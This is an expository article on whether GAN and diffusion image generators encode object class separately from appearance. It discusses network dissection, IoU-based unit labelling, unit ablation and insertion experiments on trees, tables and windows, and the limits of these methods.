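# Whether image generators represent what an object is separately from how it looks

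## What it means to represent an object apart from its appearance

An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers, a text prompt or both into a picture. Suppose one draws a wooden door on a barn and then a stone-framed door on a church. It could do this in two ways. The network may have one internal variable for "door", active both times, and other variables for the material and the form of the frame. Or it may have one pattern for barn doors and another for church doors, with nothing in common between them. Either mechanism could produce both pictures, so the pictures alone can't show which one the network uses.

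The web page for *GAN Dissection*, a study of an earlier type of image generator called generative adversarial networks (GANs), presents a cruder version of the choice. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) write there that a computer could compose a scene from objects it knows, or memorise an image and replay it. They see evidence for at least some composition. For example, the same neurons produce a heavy door in a big stone wall and a small curtain door in a hut. But evidence that a network doesn't just replay memorised images is not enough to show that it has a variable for "door". A network with forty separate door patterns and no such variable could still compose scenes that never occurred in its training by putting each pattern into them.

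### How the networks make an image

A generator computes an image in stages called layers, each of which transforms the previous layer's output. In the networks of the early studies, a layer's output is a stack of grids. Each grid is called a feature map, and the channel that produces it is called a unit. A high value at the lower left of a unit's feature map means that the unit is active at the lower left of the image. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studies a generator that turns 512 random numbers into an image of 256 by 256 pixels through 15 layers. Its fourth layer has 512 units, each with a map of 8 by 8 positions, so each position corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, roughly the size of a door or a small tree in the image.

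A "lamp" unit in an image generator is active before any picture exists, and Bau and colleagues stress that it is part of the computation that renders the lamp. In a network that recognises images, by contrast, a "lamp" unit responds to a lamp already in the picture.

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN, whose training sets two networks against each other. The discriminator $D$ receives an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data. The generator $G$ receives random numbers $z$ and outputs an image. Training adjusts $D$ to tell real from generated and adjusts $G$ to make $D$ fail; the comparison in the paper is with police and counterfeiters. With $x$ for a real image and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average,

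$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

In the ideal solution, the generator $G$ reproduces the distribution of the training images and the discriminator $D$ outputs one half for every image. The training formula scores only finished images, so a generator with one variable for doors gets the same score as one with forty separate door patterns if both draw the same pictures equally often. Nobody specified that a generator should have a door variable, even if it has one.

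By 2021 Dhariwal and Nichol, in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, could report better image quality from diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in steps. The basic recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Training takes a real image $x_0$, picks a step $t$ between 1 and 1,000, and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

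$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon.$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, where almost none of the image remains. The network predicts the noise $\epsilon$ from $x_t$ and $t$, and its error is the squared distance between the predicted and actual noise. To make a new picture, the procedure starts from pure noise and runs the network at every step from 1,000 down to 1. Each step removes part of the predicted noise, and every step except the last also adds a little fresh noise.

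Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved this process from pixels to a smaller compressed grid, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. They also added a general way to feed in text. A text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors. At several layers of the image network, each image position then receives a weighted mix of those vectors, with the largest weights on the vectors that best match the activity at that position. This operation is called cross-attention. Some newer designs merge text and image processing further. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes one such design, Qwen-Image, in which text and image have separate weights but share a single attention operation. The text encoder can be trained with the image network or pretrained and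 frozen, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

Text encoders have grown from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, to large language models, but image networks may use little of what the larger encoders supply. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) replaced each word's vector with an average over unrelated sentences that had the word in the same position. This removes whatever the encoder had computed about how the words in the prompt relate to each other. Three current models still produced pictures that an AI judge rated on a par with those made from the original vectors, even for prompts that paired several objects with several colours. If the judge is reliable, much of the matching of colours to objects, such as "red" to "cube", happens in the image network.

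The kind of input a generator receives affects how a door variable might arise. A prompt such as "a wooden door" gives the network the object and the material as separate words, whereas the random numbers that enter a GAN have no such division. A study of a text-driven model therefore needs to test whether the image network preserves the separation already present in the prompt.

### Class, individual and appearance

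"What an object is" can mean its class (a dog) or its individual identity (this dog, with the torn ear). Methods that copy a subject from one picture into others concern the individual. *CSD-VAR* (2025), for instance, describes a method that learns two representations from a single image, one for its subject and one for its style, so that a generator can reproduce either without the other. Success would separate an individual from a style, but it would not show whether the generator has a variable for the class, since a representation of a particular dog may include the colour of its coat.

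"How it looks" also covers two things. Local appearance is the colour, texture, material and detailed form of one object. Global style is how the whole picture is rendered, for example as a watercolour or a photograph. A network might well separate global style from objects but fail to separate local appearance, because a watercolour wash affects every object alike while oak grain belongs to the door. *The Cow of Rembrandt* (2025), a study of how text-to-image models handle artistic prompts, says that content is usually easy to identify but that style is "far more elusive" and changes meaning from one research task to another. Two studies that both report separating "style" may therefore have measured different properties.

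Shape is hard to classify because it is partly what an object is and partly how it looks. Some of a door's shape makes it a door: it is upright, about the height of a person, and reaches the ground. The rest, such as an arched or square top, is how that particular door looks. Researchers classify shape differently. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, count shape and spatial layout as content, along with object identity, and use "style" for texture, palette and artistic rendering. Bau and colleagues treat shape as part of appearance, listing it with size and style among the things that vary when they switch on the same door units in different places.

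Whether form counts as part of the object or part of its appearance affects what a result can show. Saha and colleagues use test images that show each scene in 100 artistic styles, so a door in a given scene has the same outline in every style. A network could score perfectly on that test without representing anything that arched and square doors have in common. For studying "door" as a class, it is more useful to treat coarse form as part of the class and detailed form as part of appearance, although there is no sharp line between them.

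### Information present and information factored

When a GAN generates an image of a door, each layer must contain the information that the door will appear. Write the generator as two parts in sequence, $r = h(z)$ and $x = f(r)$, where $r$ is the whole activity of one layer and $x$ is the image. Since $r$ determines the image, anyone with $r$ and the later layers could compute the image and look for the door. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) therefore argue in *GAN Dissection* that the open question is how $r$ encodes the door. In a diffusion model, one layer at one step does not determine the image, because the prompt enters again at later layers and later steps, so researchers also need to check whether the information is present at all.

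Their proposal is a factoring. Take an object class $c$ and some positions $P$ in the feature maps. Divide the units of the layer into a set $U$ and all the others, $\bar U$. The activity at those positions then splits in two:

$$r_P = (r_{U,P},\; r_{\bar U,P}).$$

Any layer can be split this way on paper. The substantive claim is that for some, preferably small, set $U$, whether $c$ appears at $P$ depends mainly on $r_{U,P}$ and is insensitive to $r_{\bar U,P}$. This can hold to varying degrees.

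A hypothetical layer with two units illustrates the difference. In one version, unit 1 is on when there is a door and unit 2 is on when the material is wood. In another, unit 1 is on for a wooden door and unit 2 is on for a stone door. Both versions contain the fact that there is a door, since in the second, either unit being on implies one. But in the second version, switching on either unit also specifies the material, so "door" can't be switched on while the material is determined elsewhere.

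A third arrangement is easy to mistake for a tangle. Let $a$ be the strength of "door" and $b$ the strength of "wood", and suppose unit 1 carries $a+b$ and unit 2 carries $a-b$. Changing either unit alone alters both properties. But raising both units by the same amount changes only "door", and raising one while lowering the other by the same amount changes only "wood". Each property corresponds to a direction in the layer's activity rather than to a single unit.

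Saha and colleagues distinguish three claims about how a network separates two functions. The strictest is that the functions use different units. A weaker claim is that some rotation of the network's activity separates them, and the weakest is that some invertible linear map does, with a limit on how far it may stretch the space. In one kind of recurrent network trained on small decision tasks, sets of units scored 0.00 on their index of separation, the best rotation 0.37 and the best linear map 0.47. These figures do not carry over to image generators, because those networks do not produce images and the vision models in the same paper only recognise them. But in a generator too, failing to find a unit for doors does not show that there is no door variable. A search that is free to choose directions may also fit chance patterns in its sample, so the paper scores every separation on data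 that the search did not use.

### Four tests

A unit or direction is *invariant* if it still represents the same thing when position, appearance and scene change. A unit that is active only for plank doors in barns does not represent doors in general, however reliably it responds to those doors. Bau and colleagues report a better candidate for a unit that represents tables, which is active for tables of different colours, materials and shapes.

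Neuroscientists also call a whole population of cells invariant when it has lost information. Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, distinguish a population that drops the information about, say, lighting from one that keeps it along directions separate from those for the object, and from one that mixes it with information about the object (an entangled code). Using recordings from two visual areas of monkeys, they rotated the differences between object classes onto the directions in which pictures of a single class differ from each other. This kept the proportion of the two kinds of variation the same but made a decoder much worse at telling the classes apart. A layer that determines a generator's image cannot drop all information about appearance, because a door in the image must have some colour. Only part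 of the layer can be invariant, and the layer as a whole either factors object and appearance or entangles them.

*Specificity* concerns what else changes when units are set to zero. Zeroing an entire layer removes every door, but also the rest of the scene. Door units are specific if zeroing them leaves the walls and trees in place. The walls and trees need not match the original pixel for pixel, since something has to fill the gap where the door was.

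A unit can follow an object without producing it; an apparent door unit might draw the steps that usually lead up to a door. The test of *causal control* therefore requires intervention. Ablation forces the units in $U$ to zero and insertion forces them to a high value $k$, both at chosen positions, while the remaining activity keeps its original values:

$$x_{\text{ablated}} = f(0,\, r_{\text{rest}}), \qquad x_{\text{inserted}} = f(k,\, r_{\text{rest}}).$$

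Bau and colleagues say that $U$ causes an object if the object appears in the second image and disappears from the first. A unit may track an object well and still not be needed to draw it. In the later study, they found pictures with large windows in which their window unit was inactive, so other units can presumably draw windows too.

Units could pass all of these tests even if the model had no separate variable for the door's material. The building as a whole might determine the material, in which case no intervention could put a stone door in a wooden barn. *Double dissociation* rules this out by requiring a second intervention with the opposite effect. Saha and colleagues take the standard from neuroscience, where damage to one brain region impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse.

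In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an image generator produces 100 pictures, each with a wooden door. One intervention is meant to change the door into a wooden window, and the other is meant to change it into a stone door. After each intervention, someone counts how many pictures still show a door and how many still show wood.

| Intervention (invented numbers) | Still a door | Still wooden |
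|---|---|---|
| Change the object units | 12 | 94 |
| Change the material units | 95 | 9 |

The object units and material units show an imperfect double dissociation. Changing the object units removes 88 doors and 6 wooden surfaces, while changing the material units removes 5 doors and 91 wooden surfaces.

If the lower row instead read 10 and 9, with the upper row unchanged, the object units would still look selective, but the reason could be that door outlines are more fragile than wood grain. Mild damage of any kind would then destroy the doors and spare the grain, and heavier damage would destroy both. Varying the amount of damage alone could not produce the table as printed, because doors suffer more than wood in one row and less in the other.

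The imagined intervention swaps the door for a window instead of deleting it because a deleted door has no material left to measure. An experiment that only removes objects can test whether other objects and the overall rendering style survive, but it can't test whether the object's own material, in this case wood, does.

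## Matching single units to objects in generated images

To switch off a generator's door units, researchers must first find them among its hundreds of units. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced a way to do this for networks that recognise images. They compared where each unit is active with where people had marked objects, materials, colours and other concepts in a large set of pictures. Nobody has marked the pictures that a generator makes, but a segmentation network can replace the human markings, as Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network*. This separate network labels the pixels of an image by object, part, material and colour, and researchers can run it on generated pictures as well as photographs.

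### From a feature map to a label

To test whether a unit in the fourth layer matches tables, for example, the procedure first enlarges the unit's 8 by 8 feature map to the size of the image by interpolation. The pixels where the enlarged map exceeds a threshold form the unit's mask. The segmentation network supplies a second mask of the pixels that show a table. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one of them.

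If the unit's mask has 120 pixels, the table has 200 and they share 80, the union has 120 + 200 − 80 = 240 pixels, and the IoU is 80/240 = 0.33. Two-thirds of the mask lies on the table, and it covers two-fifths of the table. Quite different masks can get almost the same score. For example, a 66-pixel mask that lies wholly on the table scores 66/200 = 0.33.

The actual measurement adds up pixels over many images before dividing. Let $M_u(x)$ be the mask of unit $u$ in image $x$ and $S_c(x)$ the pixels that show class $c$. With $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over generated images,

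$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,|M_u(x) \cap S_c(x)|}{\mathbb{E}_x\,|M_u(x) \cup S_c(x)|}.$$

If the unit is active in pictures without a table, the union therefore grows and the score falls. The procedure repeats the comparison for every class and labels the unit with the class that scores highest. In their 2018 study of GANs, Bau and colleagues used a segmentation network that distinguishes 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. They added more part labels by dividing the box around each object into top, bottom, left and right halves, so a unit can be labeled as matching the top of a chair.

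The threshold differs between the two main studies. In 2018, Bau and colleagues set a threshold for each pair of unit and class. Using a separate set of images, they chose the value that maximised the information the two masks share divided by the total information in both. This ratio is 0 when the masks are independent and 1 when each determines the other. In 2020, Bau and colleagues set one threshold per unit, whatever the class, to select the top 1% of the unit's activity over all positions and images.

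The 1% rule limits how high the IoU can be. If a mask covers 1% of all pixels and a class fills 10%, the IoU can't exceed 0.01/0.10 = 0.10, even when the whole mask lies inside the class. A class that fills more than a quarter of all pixels can't reach 0.04, the minimum for a label in the 2020 paper. An IoU of 0.10 under this rule may therefore indicate a closer match than 0.20 under the 2018 rule, so the scores in the two papers can't be compared directly.

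### Units for tables, sofas and ovens

Bau and colleagues applied the method to Progressive GANs, which are trained first on small images and then on larger ones. This design is now several generations old. Each generator learned a single kind of scene, such as kitchens or churches, from photographs without object labels.

The table unit described earlier is in the third layer of a dining-room generator. It matched tables with an IoU of 0.34 over a sample of 1,000 images. The tables varied in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and how much clutter stood on them, and Bau and colleagues could see nothing obvious that the matched regions shared except that they were tables. A comparable unit in a living-room generator matched sofas with an IoU of 0.29.

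Other units matched the same objects. In the same layer of the dining-room generator, 31 of 512 units matched tables or parts of tables, and in the fourth layer of the living-room generator, 65 of 512 units matched sofas. The 31 units might all follow tables in general, or each might follow a part, such as the top or the legs. They might also divide tables by kind, with some units for round glass tables and others for long wooden ones, which would resemble the generator with forty separate door patterns and no variable for "door". The best-matching unit matched varied tables, which is evidence against this last possibility for that unit, but the count of 31 doesn't show whether it holds for the others.

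In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues examined the fifth layer of a generator of kitchen images and found 19 units that matched objects, 41 that matched parts of objects, one that matched a material and six that matched colours. Units for ovens responded to ovens of various styles, and units for stools responded to stools of various colours and shapes. The other 445 of the layer's 512 units matched no label well enough, so dissection reveals little about what they do.

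The number of matching units also depends on how a generator is trained. In the 2018 comparison, giving the Progressive GAN's discriminator statistics about a whole batch of images raised the number of kinds of objects, parts and materials with a matching unit by more than 40%. A further change, rescaling the activity at each position, raised the number of matching units by 19%. A generator can evidently draw the same scenes, though less realistically, with fewer units that match objects, so finding such units in one design does not guarantee that another has them.

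### Objects in the middle layers, surfaces later

Bau and colleagues also ran the method on every layer of a living-room generator with 14 internal layers. In the first layer, no units matched objects except two that tended to match the ceiling. In layers 4 to 7, many units matched objects and parts of objects. From layer 10 on, units matched local patterns such as materials, edges and colours. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a shorter account of the same work, describes these late patterns as materials and shapes, so some local form may also arise late.

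This order suggests that a generator determines an object's class before its surface. The layers run in sequence, and the random numbers enter only at the start. If units for "sofa" appear in the fourth layer and units for surfaces only in the tenth, the earlier layers may determine that there will be a sofa at the lower left, and the later ones may then produce its leather surface.

The random numbers at the input already determine the leather, and the layers only change the form of that information. The experiment found that objects become readable from single units in earlier layers than surfaces do. But the fourth layer could still specify the leather as a direction spread over many units, like the combined "door" and "wood" signals in the two-unit layer described earlier, and a search through single units would miss it.

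The grid sizes also make this order more likely. An edge a few pixels wide can't show up in the fourth layer's 8 by 8 map, whereas the fourteenth layer has a value for every pixel. Units that match edges are therefore unlikely to be found in the fourth layer, whatever the network represents there. Grid size explains less about materials, because a wooden floor can cover many positions even on a coarse grid.

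The label vocabulary may also have inflated the ratio of 60 object or part units to one material unit in the kitchen generator. The 2020 study had labels for 335 object classes and 1,452 parts, but only 25 materials and 11 colours, so a unit with no clear preference had many more chances to be labelled an object or part than a material. The vocabulary can't explain why the proportions change from layer to layer, since the labels stay the same. The segmentation network doesn't seem especially poor at materials either, as its average IoU on its own task is 54.2% for materials and 23.4% for objects.

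The middle layers also contain a small counterexample. When people described the fourth-layer units of a generator of living-room images in their own words, one word they agreed on was "wicker", which is a material. Later generators that accept separate inputs at different layers allow a more direct test of the order.

### Whether people see the same thing

The word "wicker" comes from a check that Bau and colleagues ran on every unit in that layer. For each unit, 5 to 9 online workers saw the images that activated it most, with the active patches highlighted, and described the patches in one or two words. For 201 of the 512 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word.

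The automatic method gave a label with an IoU above 0.05 to 154 of these 201 units. For 104 of them, the label was the same word that people had used, and most of the others differed only slightly, such as "ottoman" for "sofa" or "painting" for "picture". In a second round, 149 of the 154 automatic labels were each accepted by most raters. This is good agreement, but it does not show how accurate the automatic labels are on the 311 units for which people had no common word.

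For another 47 units, raters agreed on a word but the method gave no confident label. One of these units was active on the white bars above and below some pictures, which the segmentation network has no label for. In the five cases where raters rejected the automatic label, they had seen only the 20 images that activated the unit most, while the method's label was computed over 1,000. In one case the highlighted areas in the top images were mostly sofas, but over the full sample the unit was active mostly on ceilings.

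Judging a unit by its strongest images has a known weakness, according to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025). Raters measure only how many of those images show the concept, so a label that is too broad gets full marks. In the paper's example, a unit is active on dogs and cats but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Every image that activates it shows an animal, so "animal" scores as well as the correct label, "pet". The intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for "pet" but only 0.5 for "animal", because the union includes the animals that leave the unit inactive.

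Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such scores, on vision and language models, by deleting half of a concept's labels at random or by adding false ones. A sound score should fall in both cases. IoU was one of only five that passed. They present the tests as a minimum requirement, and no score can identify the right concept if it is missing from the list of labels. In their example of the concept "pet", "dog" would have had the highest IoU, 0.67, if the list had contained "dog", "cat" and "animal" but not "pet". The same problem arises when dissecting a generator if a unit responds to flat surfaces at waist height and the nearest available label is "table".

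The unit that switched from sofas to ceilings shows that a label can also depend on the sample of images. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes repeating the labelling on resampled data, which works with any labelling method. The result is a set of candidate concepts, with a statistical guarantee on how often such sets contain the right one. For a unit like this, a set containing both "sofa" and "ceiling" would reflect the uncertainty better than either label alone. The unit counts from 2018 and 2020 have no margins of error. Repeating the procedure on new samples would add them, but it would require more computation and would not remove a bias that is the same in every sample.

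### What else a matched unit might follow

One such bias is position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dining tables always lie within a central region that makes up a quarter of the picture, and that they fill half of that region on average. A unit that is active over exactly this region in every picture, whether or not there is a table, has an IoU of 0.125/0.25 = 0.5. That is higher than the real table unit's score, even though this unit does not respond to anything in the picture. Real scenes are less regular, but photographs of rooms tend to have the ceiling at the top and the furniture further down. The two ceiling units in the first layer may be active at the top of the image whether or not a ceiling is there.

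Comparing images with and without an object avoids this problem, because a unit that is always active in the same place would be active in both. Bau and colleagues did this for unit 314 of the kitchen generator, which matches parts of windows. They took 800 images in which windows covered more than 5% of the area and 800 in which they did not, and recorded the unit's highest activity in each. A threshold on this value predicted whether windows covered more than 5% of an image with 78.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

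Unit 314 clearly carries some information about windows, but far from all of it, since it was inactive in some pictures with large windows. In his doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, Bau (2021) calls the idea of one neuron for one concept simplistic and notes that most neuroscientists now favour codes spread over many cells. He uses the simple idea as a starting point for asking which units correspond to which concepts. The result for unit 314 would fit well with either a class variable spread over twenty units or several separate variables for different kinds of window.

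Context could also account for some of the 78.2%. Kitchens with large windows may be brighter, or may more often have a sink below the window. A unit that responds to daylight would then predict windows reasonably well. Ruling this out would require comparing equally bright kitchens with and without windows, or changing the unit and seeing whether a window disappears.

The most important confound here is typical appearance. If 34% of all table pixels are wooden, a unit that covers every wooden table perfectly and ignores all others has an IoU of 0.34. The same score could therefore come from a mediocre unit for tables or a perfect unit for wooden tables. The evidence against the second possibility is the variety of tables in the ten images that activate the unit most, which Bau and colleagues display. They give only one IoU for all tables. A more systematic test would sort the generated tables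 by material and compute a separate IoU for wood, glass and cloth. These scores should be about equal if the unit represents tables as such.

### How loose the labels are

The minimum score for a label is low. The 2020 paper requires an IoU above 0.04. When the 2018 paper counts units by class, it requires an IoU above 0.05 and agreement on over 75% of all pixels. A unit can meet both of these conditions by chance. If its mask covers a random tenth of all pixels and an object class also covers a tenth, they overlap on 1% of the pixels and their union is 19%, which gives an IoU of 0.053. They also agree on 82% of the pixels, most of which neither covers. Chance matches are less of a problem under the 1% rule, where a random mask scores below 0.01 for any class and 0.04 is at least four times the chance level.

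Some units match an object label only weakly. MIT CSAIL's *13/96 units covering 7 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, a list of labels for the first layer of a classifier, gives one unit the object label "sky" with an IoU of 0.06. Most of its neighbours have colour or texture labels, such as "red" and "veined". Units that early in a classifier take input from only a small patch of the image, so this one probably responds to something like a smooth pale surface, which skies have.

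A low IoU does not always mean a bad label, however. In the 2020 study, a unit of a scene classifier matched airplanes with an IoU of only 0.09, but a threshold on its highest activity separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy on images the classifier had never seen. The unit's mask fits the outline of an airplane poorly, although the unit is active when an airplane is present. Raising the minimum IoU would discard useful units like this one along with the empty matches.

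Chance also can't explain most of the matches, at least in classifiers. *Network dissection* (Bau, 2017), a blog post on the original study, reports that single units are much easier to interpret than random combinations of the same units. If units matched labels only because there were hundreds to choose from, random combinations should match just as well.

### Errors of the segmentation network

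All the scores rely on a segmentation network that makes mistakes. Its IoU on objects averages 23.4% across hundreds of classes, which probably understates how well it finds common furniture. It was also trained on photographs, so it can mislabel generated images. In the distorted bedrooms generated by an older GAN, it found "sky", "ground" and "building". Bau and colleagues removed many of these spurious labels by measuring how far the images that most activate each unit depart from real photographs, and leaving out units above a certain distance.

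Such errors are random or at least conspicuous, but a shortcut shared by both networks would be harder to notice. Suppose the segmentation network recognises tables largely by a brown, flat surface in the middle of a room, and the generator's unit is active when it generates such a surface. The two masks would agree closely, and both would miss a blue plastic table. A high IoU would then reflect a typical appearance that both networks learned from similar photographs. Human raters provide some protection because they would recognise the blue table if they saw it, but the raters in the 2018 check saw only images that strongly activated the unit.

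In networks that recognise images, researchers can separate an object's form from its usual texture directly by repainting a photograph in the style of another picture, which keeps the outlines but changes the surface, and checking whether a unit still responds. In the supplement to their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues use a stylisation method of this kind to analyse how sensitive units are to texture and shape, but they apply it to the scene classifier, VGG-16, and not to the kitchen generator. The generator can't be given a repainted picture because its input is random numbers. Testing whether its table units still correspond to tables when oak becomes plastic requires either many generated tables in both materials or a way to change the material inside the network.

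## Removing objects by switching units off

Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, tried to make a generator stop drawing windows. Their model, the DCGAN, generated bedrooms of 64 by 64 pixels after training on about three million photographs. They drew 52 boxes by hand around windows in 150 of its pictures, then fitted a logistic regression to the activity in the second-highest convolutional layer to tell positions inside the boxes from random positions in the same pictures. The regression gave each feature map a weight, which was positive if high activity there made a window more likely. They removed all 200 maps with positive weights from every position and compared new bedrooms generated with and without them.

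Most of the windows disappeared. Some became doors or mirrors, which look much like windows at that size. The room layouts stayed similar, though the pictures got worse. Radford and colleagues took this as a sign that the generator had done a good job of disentangling the scene from the objects in it.

The surviving layout is weak evidence for that. The second-highest layer is close to the finished picture, and the bed and walls already have their places there, so few changes to it could rearrange the room. The mirrors are more interesting because a bright rectangle stayed on the wall but was no longer a window, as expected if the 200 maps carried the class and other maps carried the form. But the regression gave a positive weight to any map that was more active on windows than elsewhere, including maps for daylight or pale surfaces, and a window without daylight looks like a mirror. The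 paper gives example pictures but no count of windows and no comparison with dropping 200 other maps.

### Measuring the effect of a set of units

In 2018 Bau and colleagues looked for much smaller sets of units and chose them by what they do to the picture. Their measure is the average causal effect (ACE). Let $s_c(x)$ be 1 at a position where the segmentation network finds class $c$ in image $x$, and 0 elsewhere. With $x_i$ for the image after forcing the set $U$ on and $x_a$ for the image after forcing it to zero,

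$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)].$$

The average runs over random inputs $z$ and positions $P$. To compare rare classes with common ones, Bau and colleagues also divide by the share of the picture that the class normally fills.

Adding and subtracting the unmodified image $x$ splits the measure into what insertion adds and what ablation removes:

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \big(\mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x)]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}[s_c(x)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]\big).$$

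A set can therefore score well on only one half. For example, suppose trees fill 20% of all positions, and units A and B are both active at exactly those positions. The later layers might draw a tree if either unit is on, or only if both are.

| Later layers draw a tree if | Units changed | Trees, forced on | Trees, forced off | ACE (invented numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| either unit is on | A | 100% | 20% | 0.80 |
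| either unit is on | A and B | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| both units are on | A | 20% | 0% | 0.20 |
| both units are on | A and B | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

If either unit is enough to produce a tree, A alone gets a high ACE of 0.80, even though zeroing it removes no trees. If both units are needed, A alone gets only 0.20, even though zeroing it removes every tree. The pair gives the full effect in both cases. Bau and colleagues found that objects in real generators tend to depend on more than one unit, so they searched for sets of units.

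A layer of 512 units has about $4 \times 10^{35}$ different sets of 20, far too many to try. The search therefore replaces the choice of a set with a mask $\alpha$, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each unit, and intervenes partially:

$$x'_a = f\big((1-\alpha)\odot r_P,\; r_{\text{rest}}\big), \qquad x'_i = f\big(\alpha \odot k + (1-\alpha)\odot r_P,\; r_{\text{rest}}\big).$$

Here $r_P$ is the activity of all units at the chosen positions, $\odot$ multiplies unit by unit, and $k$ holds each unit's average activity at positions where the class is present. If a unit's activity is 2, its $k$ is 10 and its mask value is 0.25, partial ablation lowers the activity to 1.5 and partial insertion raises it to 4. Because the mask varies continuously, gradient descent can improve it step by step:

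$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_\alpha \big(-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2\big).$$

The mask's initial values are the units' IoU scores, scaled so that the best-matching unit starts at 1. Half of the training positions contain the class, and the other half lack it but would contain it if every unit there were set to $k$. This excludes positions where the generator can't produce the class, such as the sky when the class is doors. After the search, Bau and colleagues keep the 20 units with the largest mask values.

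The researchers added the L2 penalty, the term with $\lambda$, to get a minimal set of units. The penalty keeps the mask small overall, but it does not favour a few large entries, because for a given total the L2 norm is lowest when every unit gets an equal share. The set is small because the researchers cut it off at 20 units. They used the same cutoff for every class so that they could compare classes and models, which means 20 is not a measure of how many units the generator uses for trees.

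### Trees and the walls behind them

In their main experiment on trees, in 2020, Bau and colleagues ranked the units in the fourth layer of a church-image generator by how well their activations overlapped with trees (measured by IoU), then zeroed the top 20. Over 10,000 random images, tree pixels fell by 53.3%. If all 512 units in the layer had contributed equally to trees, the expected loss would have been about 4%. The remaining trees were fewer and smaller. Buildings did not change, and the pictures looked about as realistic as before.

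The new picture showed walls and windows where a tree had stood in front of a church. Bau and colleagues think the generator had already computed these details, though the original picture didn't show them, and that it therefore models the scene and not just the visible pixels. If so, the feature maps contain activity for both the wall and the tree at the same position, and normally only the tree appears in the picture.

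The later layers may also have created the wall only after the tree units were switched off. These layers combine each position with its neighbours, so they could easily fill a gap surrounded by brickwork with more brickwork. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by zeroing the tree units and replacing all other activity at that position with values from a different picture, such as one with open sky there. If the same wall still appeared, it would have come from the neighbours, whereas its disappearance would mean that the replaced activity had specified it. Bau and colleagues describe no such experiment. Their result does show that the generator can remove a tree without removing the building, which many models that store whole patches of scenery could not do.

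Buildings are an easy test of specificity because they have little in common with trees. A hedge or an ivy-covered wall would be a harder test. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) shows why it matters to test similar objects. It examined methods that delete a concept from newer text-to-image models by editing the models' weights rather than zeroing units. After the deletion of "cup", all the edited models drew recognisable cups less than 10% of the time, but their accuracy on "wine glass" also fell, from more than 90% to less than 50%. In general, the concepts most similar to the deleted one were damaged most. If zeroing the tree units had damaged hedges as much as that, the comparison with buildings would not have shown it.

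### Tables, chairs and bedroom windows

Bau and colleagues used the ACE search to find a set of 20 units for each of five object classes in a generator of conference rooms. Across 1,000 random images, zeroing the relevant set removed most people, curtains or windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser, but rarely disappeared. In bedrooms, however, windows were as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms. In some scenes the windows shrank or turned into paintings, much as the DCGAN's windows had turned into mirrors.

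Bau and colleagues concluded that not every object has a simple causal encoding. They suspect that the difficulty of removing an object depends on how much the generator has learned to vary whether it appears. Conference rooms almost always have chairs, and building codes require windows in bedrooms, so the training photographs included few examples of either room without them. This explanation is plausible because an object that is in nearly every picture hardly needs a variable to switch it on. The network's fixed weights can draw it by default, and zeroing a unit's activity does not change those weights.

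Redundancy among units would also produce these failures. In the dining-room generator, 31 units in one layer matched tables or their parts. If the conference-room generator has about as many, zeroing 20 would leave about 11 active. The older experiment is also consistent with redundancy. Most bedroom windows disappeared when Radford and colleagues dropped 200 maps, but most windows remained when Bau and colleagues zeroed 20 units. The two experiments used different networks and layers, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

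Zeroing more units would help explain why the tables remain. If the cause is redundancy, switching off 40 or 60 table units should remove the tables and leave the rest of the room intact. If the weights draw tables by default, the tables should remain until the rest of the room degrades too. Bau and colleagues published a curve showing that trees shrank steadily as more units were zeroed, but they published no such curve for tables.

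Finding the right additional units could be difficult, because a backup may do nothing until the main units fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that measuring components one at a time in an intact language model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a component unrelated to the task. Its method first removes a primary set of components, then ranks the others by how much their effects have grown. This recovered a previously documented group of backups in GPT-2, a small language model, and the method also worked on eight other models. Applying it to the conference rooms would mean zeroing the 20 table units and then testing each of the other 492. Any unit that had no effect on tables before the 20 were zeroed but a large effect afterward would be a backup. If there were none, redundancy within that layer would become an unlikely explanation. Nobody appears to have tried this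 on the generators from 2018.

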